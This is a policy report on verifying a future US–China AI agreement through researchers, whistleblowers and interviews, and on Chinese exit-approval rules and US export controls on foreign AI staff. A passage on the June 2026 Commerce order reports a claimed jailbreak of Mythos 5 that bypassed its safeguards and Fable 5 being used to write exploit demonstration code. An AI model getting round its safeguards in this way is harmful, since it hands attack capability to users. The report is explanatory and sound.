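# State restrictions on AI researchers' travel and contact, and what they do to treaty verification

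## How inspectors learn from people, and what they need in order to do so

An international agreement on AI development would limit how states build advanced AI systems, for example by capping the computing power used to train a single model. Each party would want verification, meaning checks that the others keep to those limits. The verifier is the state or international body that carries out the checks, and the inspected state is the one being checked. Verification could rely partly on people, such as engineers who report a violation, researchers who answer an inspector's questions, and officials who talk to a foreign intelligence service.

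Governments also restrict these researchers' travel and contacts. China requires some AI researchers to get official permission before traveling abroad, according to press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. The United States uses export controls, visas and vetting to limit what foreign nationals may work on. If two states agree to limit AI development, what can each learn from the other's researchers, and what happens when those researchers can't travel or talk freely?

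No treaty with inspections of this kind is in force, so the question concerns a future agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Their announcements, both presented in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this gives anyone a right to inspect. President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to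 VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a full draft treaty with interviews and inspections. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants governments to halt work on AI that would far surpass human abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty is missing. Verification also affects that will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states are able to check it.

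### What chips and data centres leave hidden

Most plans for verification begin with hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large buildings and use a lot of power. Inspectors can count the chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect real difficulty below 100.

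Research on training methods can take place near the bottom of that range. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two AI models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers had worked out around half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

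A better training method that outsiders haven't noticed also weakens the checks on hardware. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. Three more years at that pace would cut it by a factor of 27, and a cluster that was too small to worry about at the start might by then be large enough to matter.

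Hidden research can make only limited progress on a handful of chips. Scher notes that practitioners report many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and that several of the most important innovations show a different benefit at large scale than at small. Anyone who wants to push the frontier therefore has to run bigger experiments at some point, and those are easier to spot. Hardware monitoring will tend to miss the early stage of the work, when the people doing it may be the only good source of information.

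Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects, meaning AI development that a state or company hides from the verifier. For declared developers, which the verifier knows about and monitors by agreement, he prefers automated methods such as software that screens their code. He calls his ranking of methods informal. He based it on precedents from other fields and his own weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and nobody has yet tested it on an AI agreement.

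### Three channels

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest definition of people-based verification, which it calls "personnel-based". This approach relies on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without anybody disclosing or leaking the secret, and the verifier looks for such disclosures. The working paper, written mostly at the American research institute RAND, describes three channels for finding them, alongside technical methods that monitor the chips.

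In a whistleblower programme, staff take the initiative and knowingly report a violation, such as a forbidden training run, a false declaration or an attempt to cheat another check. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could also let employees read the parts of their employer's declarations that cover their own work. An engineer who is unaware of any violation might still notice that the declaration describes a different project from the one she worked on. A verifier can run such a programme without the inspected state's help, but the programme would lose much of what makes it effective, above all regular in-person meetings with staff.

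In an interview, the inspector takes the initiative, and the staff member may reveal a violation unintentionally by contradicting a colleague's account or lying unconvincingly. The inspected state has to cooperate by admitting the inspectors and making its people available. States have accepted this before. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's personnel, as Scher notes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may interview operators on some of its visits. The main weakness of interviews is that accomplices can agree on a story in advance, and no one knows how often they would succeed.

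National intelligence services need no permission to recruit human sources, intercept communications and break into computers. Scher suggests they also use financial records that show who is renting chips or hiring. In principle they can learn anything the other channels can reveal, including the existence of an undeclared project. But spying is adversarial, and other parties to a treaty cannot easily check what a spy agency tells them. International inspectorates still depend on national intelligence. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They suggest that states with weak services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each has its own reasons to do that well.

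A violator can threaten every channel by confining the secret to a small group of people whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Baker and colleagues therefore call the reliability of the whole approach unclear, while stressing that it is cheap, familiar and available at short notice. How well it works depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are, so a government's hold over its researchers helps determine whether the method works at all.

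### What the verifier needs

Together, the proposals assume that a verifier can identify the relevant staff, reach them, speak with them in confidence, and protect them and their families afterwards.

Inspectors need to know who the relevant people are. If the inspected state draws up the list, it could leave out people who matter or send impostors. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the list with publication records and social media, testing whether each person knows what someone in that job should know, and checking whether the headcount is normal for the work. Each impostor would also be another person who could expose the deception.

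Inspectors need more than an encrypted address to reach people. The usual tools for private communication, such as the Tor network, protect a message as it crosses the internet, but they do little for a person who has a camera behind her desk or a computer that the state has already compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff come in person to a building that the verifier has secured, perhaps an office near the developer's own. The developer would have to send its relevant employees there at regular intervals. Because they would all go and stay equally long, a visit would not mark anybody out as an informant. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so their visits would have to be limited to the most relevant people, which would reduce coverage.

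Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and for interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. Neutral ground may well be abroad, and a researcher who needs permission to leave the country cannot get there unless her government agrees. An office near the laboratory would avoid the need for foreign travel, but the inspected state would have to let the verifier open it.

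The proposals differ on whether contact with researchers should be confidential, meaning that the inspected state can neither observe nor punish it. Baker and colleagues design their visits around confidential contact. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the United States and China conduct the interviews but lets the researcher's home state oversee them, to guard against misconduct by the interviewer. That worry is fair, since an interviewer from a rival power might bully a researcher, try to recruit him or seek trade secrets. But an overseer who can hear the questions can also hear the answers, so a researcher seems unlikely to confess in such an interview, though it might still expose a contradiction between two accounts. To ease the problem, Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance which questions the verifier may ask, and that employees remain free to tell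 their employer afterwards if the verifier went beyond them.

The need for protection has the most evidence behind it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases, dated 1978 to 2020, from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects gaps in the records), and four of the 30 received death threats. More than 40 per cent worried about retaliation before they spoke. Since the lists contain only people who did speak, and whose reports had some effect, the sample cannot show how many others stayed silent out of fear. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are also American. The figures support protecting whistleblowers in general, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to a researcher in China who reported a state project to foreign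 inspectors.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to address this danger. It forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, their relatives and close associates, including imprisonment, the cancellation of visas and "restriction of movement". Parties would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, give them travel documents that guarantee safe passage, and arrange their journey. The drafters found no such protection in the nuclear field, where nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from their own governments. They modelled the asylum provisions on American laws. A 1949 act admitted up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 act set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. The drafters are more hesitant about financial rewards, which may look like paying citizens to defect.

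Asylum requires that the informant and their family be able to leave the country. A rule that requires official approval for each foreign trip affects this need most directly. The rule matters less for an informant who stays at home and is never identified.

### What colleagues learn from one another

People learn much about who does what in AI research without any inspection. Researchers meet at conferences, write papers with colleagues in other countries and join unofficial dialogues, where scholars and former officials from rival states talk without a mandate to negotiate. People in these circles learn who leads which team, who has changed employer and who has stopped publishing. In small specialities, this knowledge can be nearly complete. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups are very good at attacking the security of computer hardware, and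 that they all know each other. Such specialists matter to a verifier because a state that wanted to tamper with monitored chips would probably need some of them.

Inspectorates already use the written part of this record. The IAEA systematically collects and analyses scientific literature, and Scher thinks the practice would work well for public AI research. He expects it to catch people who break the rules openly, for instance out of conviction, but not those who hide. Baker and colleagues also treat open sources as a supplement to their main methods. Informal contact will seldom reveal a violation by itself, but it provides names and a sense of what is normal, so someone might notice if a well-known researcher goes silent. Because this contact happens without a treaty, no treaty protects it.

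### How many people there are

All of this would be hopeless if the relevant staff ran to millions. For the researchers themselves the numbers are much smaller. Baker and colleagues counted the names in the credits of three prominent models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

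The companies did not define "contributor" the same way, so the differences between the rows mean little. The GPT-4 figures leave out staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. The lists probably also omit many people who could report certain violations, such as those who build and maintain data centres or work for suppliers.

Scher and colleagues added up similar lists for six models, three American and three Chinese, and reached 2,708 names. Only 544 of those were listed for the Chinese models, which came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Other leading companies, including Anthropic and xAI, publish too little for their staff to be counted this way, so the team estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide. Almost half of that estimate is an allowance for people missing from the lists. Scher and colleagues believe that a far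 smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

Looser definitions give larger numbers. The drafters estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, though many of them will never work on a frontier model. The main hardware companies employ around a million. Some of these wider groups would matter to a verifier looking for a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues list construction crews, chip and energy suppliers, and finance and legal staff among those who might know of one.

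An inspectorate could plausibly interview 5,000 people, and a government could just as plausibly track that many and decide which of them may go abroad. Both tasks get easier if automation reduces the number of researchers a project needs.

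## China's controls on travel by AI researchers

Some Chinese AI researchers, founders and executives reportedly need permission, called exit approval, before each trip abroad. An exit ban is stricter because it forbids a person to leave the country at all. China has published rules on exit bans, but nobody outside the government has pointed to a published rule that requires exit approval for the staff of private AI companies. Most of what outsiders know about this requirement comes from two Bloomberg reports based on unnamed sources.

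| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 March 2025 | Officials reportedly advise AI leaders to avoid the United States | Press, unnamed sources |
| 2025 | DeepSeek staff reportedly hand in their passports | Press, unnamed sources |
| March 2026 | Officials reportedly forbid two co-founders of Manus to leave China | Press, unnamed sources |
| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg reports exit approval at private firms | Press, unnamed sources |
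| 1 July 2026 | Rules on outbound investment take effect | Published law |
| 15 September 2026 | Rules on exit and entry take effect | Published law |
| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg reports exit approval for some spouses and children | Press, unnamed sources |
| 16 October 2026 | Ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies | Published draft |

### Advice and passports in 2025

The earliest of these measures was a warning. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States but did not formally ban travel there, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A few weeks earlier, President Xi Jinping had met the heads of AI companies and urged them to keep a "sense of national duty". In the account of the Journal's story given by The Decoder's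 *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, the warning also covered US allies, and executives were to visit any of these countries only when absolutely necessary. Travellers could still choose to go, though a founder who depends on official goodwill may not feel free to ignore the advice.

The Decoder also reports insiders' claims that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the authorities had ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. Officials in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening potential investors before letting them meet its managers. If officials gave the passport order, it was an early form of the controls that Bloomberg described a year later, but DeepSeek may have acted alone to guard its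 trade secrets.

Some engineers at other private companies already had to report their foreign travel plans to the authorities, but they did not necessarily need permission to go.

### How exit approval reportedly works

Bloomberg first reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign travel by people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The agencies had told a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives that the requirement applied to them. It covered overseas travel in general, whereas the 2025 advice covered only trips to the United States and its allies. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carries the Bloomberg report in full.

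Officials choose people for the list by judging how important each one is to the country, not simply by rank or employer. A junior researcher with rare knowledge could therefore need permission when her manager does not. Outsiders also can't tell from an organisation chart who is on the list.

Bloomberg's sources referred to "relevant authorities" and did not say which body draws up the list or which decides on each trip. The reporters asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment, but that doesn't show that the ministry runs the system. The ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply to requests for comment.

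The number of people on the list is unknown. Bloomberg could not establish how widely the restrictions would apply across the industry, which levels of seniority they would cover, or which roles the authorities might add. The list could be much shorter than the 544 names that Scher and colleagues counted for three Chinese models, or longer if it also includes chip designers and university staff.

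It is also not publicly known how long a decision takes, what grounds justify a refusal or whether a researcher can appeal. Neither Bloomberg report mentions a particular trip that officials refused. In practice, exit approval could be close to a ban, which would make it hard to meet these researchers abroad, or it could be a formality that mainly lets the state track who is going where.

Many outlets repeated the story, but that adds little confirmation. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) and *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) both take their account of the controls from Bloomberg. Bloomberg's report is plausible because it fits both the earlier advice and a long-standing practice in the state sector, but it rests on sources whose positions and motives readers cannot judge.

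### The older practice in the state sector

For years China has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. State companies commonly hold the passports of their senior executives and Communist Party officials. Bloomberg's reporters considered the use of such controls at private firms unusual.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain how the older controls work in law. A public official may need his organisation's approval for private travel, and the organisation may keep his passport. Travelling without approval or failing to hand the passport back is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Border officers enforce an exit restriction only when a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. Employer approval and exit restrictions operate independently,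 so an employer's permission does not stop another authority from imposing a ban.

These duties apply to people who hold public posts. Song and Guan include civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises and others who perform public functions, and they look at a person's actual work rather than the type of organisation. An ordinary researcher at DeepSeek would not seem to be covered, but the government can still bring her under travel controls by listing her as important to the country.

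Another possible route is China's State Secrets Law, which requires people with access to classified information to get approval before they go abroad. Song and Guan mention this group only briefly, advising its members to complete the relevant internal procedures before private travel. If the authorities treated work on a frontier model as a state secret, they would already have a legal basis for requiring exit approval at a private company. Neither Bloomberg report mentions this law, so the connection is a guess.

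### The Manus case

The best-documented restriction on named people in the AI industry concerns Manus, which makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks without constant direction. Its team started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment.

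In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, summoned Manus co-founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, although both were based in Singapore and neither had been charged. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* relays this account from the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

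On 27 April an office under the Commission prohibited the takeover and ordered the parties to undo it. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the exit bans after the company had cancelled the sale, according to *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) by RTP, the Portuguese public broadcaster. An unnamed source told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the restrictions on both men had ended by 8 October (*Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*). Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore, and was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus released a new version of its product.

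The bans lasted about half a year. Officials may have wanted the founders available for the investigation, or they may have used the bans as pressure to undo the sale, and the timing fits both explanations. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the regulators had achieved their aim of stopping it, and that the case could guide how China supervises other multinational AI companies with Chinese roots.

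A place on the exit approval list has no known end date and doesn't depend on suspicion of wrongdoing. The Manus bans, by contrast, concerned two people and one transaction, and ended when the transaction did. Bloomberg's sources said the approval scheme was not necessarily linked to the Manus affair.

### The exit-ban rules of September 2026

When officials stopped the Manus founders, the legal basis for exit bans was the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. Its Article 12(5) lets central government departments keep a citizen in the country on national security grounds. A new regulation now adds detail to the law. Mok (2026) dates the regulation's promulgation to 22 July 2026 in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*. The state news agency, Xinhua, announced the regulation nine days later in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration*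 (2026), and it took effect on 15 September.

Article 4 sets out three grounds for an exit ban on a Chinese citizen. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the Chinese text of the first seven articles beside an edited machine translation:

- The authorities have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally. The ban can last from six months to three years.
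- The person has engaged in unlawful activity abroad that endangers national security and interests. The range is again six months to three years, counted from the return to China.
- The person has violated rules on export control, technology import and export, or similar matters, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry and other central departments can impose this ban, and the article sets no time limit.

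The third ground matters most for AI researchers. Song and Guan read it narrowly, as requiring an actual violation, and say the authorities may not stop a person from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer. They add that the regulation creates no new general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises on trade security, takes a broader view in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026). It says Article 4 gives an explicit basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific law such as the export-control rules, and cites Manus as an example.

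The wording supports Song and Guan, since the technology clause first requires a violation. But the violation can be of "other regulations", which the article doesn't list, and the harm need only be possible. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore points to this sort of vagueness and expects outsiders to learn how China applies the rules only once there are cases. Timewell (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November, though this is a company column on trade rules and a fairly weak source.

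Article 6 requires the authority that decides on a ban to tell the banned person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how she can seek redress. The authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport, and a foreign colleague who had invited her would have no way to check beforehand.

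Article 5 of the regulation also lets China refuse entry to foreigners it has placed on a countermeasures list or a similar register. CISTEC notes that the 2013 law stops criminal suspects and defendants from leaving China, and that this could apply to a foreigner who breaks export-control rules. Foreign inspectors would need an agreement exempting them from both provisions.

### What counts as a technology violation

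How far the technology clause reaches depends on what researchers may legally share. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could transfer controlled technology across the border. A researcher might therefore commit a violation without carrying any files abroad.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that in October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, to the list of controlled technologies. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries want to prohibit the export of six and restrict the other 17, which would need a licence for each export. A large model could come under control if its training took at least 10²⁶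 arithmetic operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), or if it ranks among the world's leading models. The controls would then cover the model's weights, which are the values of those parameters, as well as its source code, architecture and training methods.

This was still a draft on 17 November, but a duty to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, such as sales and licences, had applied since 16 October. The draft excludes open-source technology and research in the public domain, and the ministries promise automatic licences for some joint research with foreigners. Under such a list, a conference talk about a published paper should be safe. If a researcher privately described an unpublished training method for a listed model, officials could treat the conversation as an unlicensed export and bar her from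 further travel. Inspectors would often ask about such methods.

### Rules on sending staff abroad

The outbound investment rules work through the employer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, describe them as the first systematic administrative regulation on the subject. The State Council approved them on 17 April 2026, ten days before the order to undo the Manus sale, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). They took effect on 1 July.

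One clause restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in relation to prohibited exports, according to the translation that the Australian Institute of International Affairs quotes. It also covers organising staff to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad. A company could therefore break the rules by moving a team to Singapore to rebuild a prohibited technology there, even if it sent no equipment or code.

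The clause applies to investors and their projects, and only where the technology itself is prohibited, so it doesn't give officials a say over each trip an engineer takes. A holiday, a conference or a meeting with a foreign academic would normally fall outside it. But companies now have their own reason to watch where their engineers go, because they could be liable for what those engineers teach.

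Together, the published rules allow the state to ban a person from travelling after a violation and to stop a company from exporting its expertise through its staff. They provide no basis for requiring a researcher who has done nothing wrong to ask permission for a short trip. Exit approval must rest on some other authority, perhaps the secrecy law, internal instructions or an order that people on the list would not want to refuse.

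### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that China had extended its exit-approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, whose work the authorities consider paramount to state security (carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). These relatives now need approval from Beijing even for short trips. Officials had recently begun to inform those affected, who included prominent startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies. Two of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that several people had already been notified about family travel.

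It is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of everyone on the list. The sources said Beijing plans to add names over time. The September exit-ban rules don't seem to provide a legal basis for the requirement, since a spouse who has broken no rule meets none of the three grounds in Article 4.

Observers disagree about how new the restrictions on relatives are. Bloomberg writes that the families of nuclear scientists, leading university researchers and state-firm executives have long faced similar restrictions. Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the extension to relatives shocking and said that, to his knowledge, China had never done this before. HK01's *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, reprinted from Lianhe Zaobao, reports both positions. The two accounts would be compatible if Doshi meant the private sector, where neither cites an earlier case.

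Bloomberg did not say why families were included. The most likely reason is that a researcher whose spouse and children remain in China has a strong incentive to return. HK01 cites a related case from 2024, when Microsoft offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers moved instead to Chinese universities and companies, where they could continue their research and stay close to their families. They made that choice themselves, but it shows how much family matters in such decisions.

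Restrictions on relatives' travel also make it harder to leave China for good. An executive could still get approval to attend a conference in Europe, but could no longer take the family along without separate state approval. Some Chinese founders already in Singapore say the reported restrictions on relatives are a reason not to go home, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*. The same controls would keep the relatives of anyone thinking of reporting a violation to foreign inspectors within the government's reach.

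### Why China restricts travel

The government's explanations are general. Article 1 of the exit-entry regulation refers to protecting travellers' rights and safeguarding "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". The commerce ministry justified the proposed export controls by citing the danger that criminals or other hostile groups could misuse AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. No official has publicly explained why AI researchers need exit approval.

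According to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed sources, Chinese officials feared in early 2025 that AI experts might reveal sensitive information abroad, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that a foreign government might detain executives to gain leverage over China. Bloomberg's 2026 reports, also based on unnamed sources, focus on the first two fears and describe a wish to keep know-how and talent from flowing to the United States. The risk of detention depends on the destination, but a leak can happen wherever a Chinese researcher talks to a foreigner, which may be why the controls now cover all foreign travel.

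The concern about losing people has some basis. HK01 cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, showing that in 2025 China lost 1,729 more top AI researchers to other countries than it gained, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145.

None of these reports identifies treaty inspectors, whistleblowers or arms control as a target. No such inspectors exist yet, so their absence from the reports is little evidence of how China would treat them under a future agreement. The government's reported fears concern commercial rivals and hostile states, so it could exempt meetings it had agreed to. It could equally decide that a foreign inspector who asks how a model was trained poses the risk that the controls are meant to prevent.

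## American export controls and visa rules for foreign AI researchers

Outside classified work, the United States does not require AI researchers to get permission to travel abroad. Its restrictions fall mainly on foreigners. Export controls limit which technology they may see, even inside the country, and visa rules limit which of them may enter. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two leading AI models. The order, which lasted 18 days, applied even to foreign employees of the company that built the models.

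### The deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology under the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. If a company in California explains a controlled design to a French engineer in its office, the regulations treat this as an export of the design to France.

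Before a company explains part of its work to a foreign researcher, it must check whether the information counts as technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, a program or another technology. Source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is also covered, but object code, the version that a computer runs, is not.

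A licence is required only for controlled technology, and BIS lists controlled items by category. Most employees of AI companies will never need controlled information, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

The company must then ask whether it would be releasing the technology. Under the regulation, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or when somebody passes it on in speech or writing. A conversation counts whether it takes place in the United States or abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not. A visitor who walks past a rack of servers has therefore probably received nothing, but an engineer who tells him how the training software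 works may have exported that technology.

According to *Deemed Exports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. Everyone else is a foreign person, and BIS looks at their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The separate rules on weapons technology are stricter. They count every country where a person holds or has held citizenship or permanent residency, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, so the same researcher would also count as Chinese.

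A company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country. Just Security describes how this works. Some exceptions let companies share certain controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the person might pass the technology on. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. US policy is to refuse licences for sharing weapons technology with Chinese nationals. Many firms manage these restrictions through written technology control plans, which set out who may see what.

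BIS exempts basic and applied research whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as well as research that uses only public information. A conference talk, a published paper or a discussion of either normally needs no licence. A private laboratory's unpublished methods are not exempt, but they need a licence only if they are controlled. China's draft list of controlled AI technologies makes a similar distinction between public research and private know-how.

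### Model weights after the diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added model weights to the control list. Weights are an obvious thing to control because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. BIS announced the rule's rescission on 13 May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

Specialists describe its status differently. Mayer Brown's lawyers write that the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule, and the export-control specialist Chris McGuire said much the same on ChinaTalk. The accounts would be consistent if BIS announced the repeal without completing the formal steps. In practice, companies do not currently need a licence for weights under the rule. If it has not been formally repealed, a later administration could revive it more quickly than it could write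 a new one.

BIS can also impose a control without using the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. He considers model weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect a developer's foreign staff.

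A model's answers can raise the same problem. The Just Security article argues that an answer is sometimes itself controlled technology, for example when a tester gets an unreleased model to explain how to build a weapon. A foreign employee could then receive controlled information from a model that is not itself controlled. Because the model produces this information on demand, the article recommends that laboratories log what staff ask and what the model answers.

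### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

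The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the dispute. An unnamed administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, bypassing its safeguards, and that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found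 the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has not published its own assessment.

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department was responsible for assessing models. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter, as they do licence applications, and did not need to.

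Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Going by the wording of the two letters, Anthropic's foreign engineers could therefore use Mythos 5, the less guarded version of the model, for four days while they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the safer version.

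According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

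### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick cited a provision on "interim controls" for emerging technology and another on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers at Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

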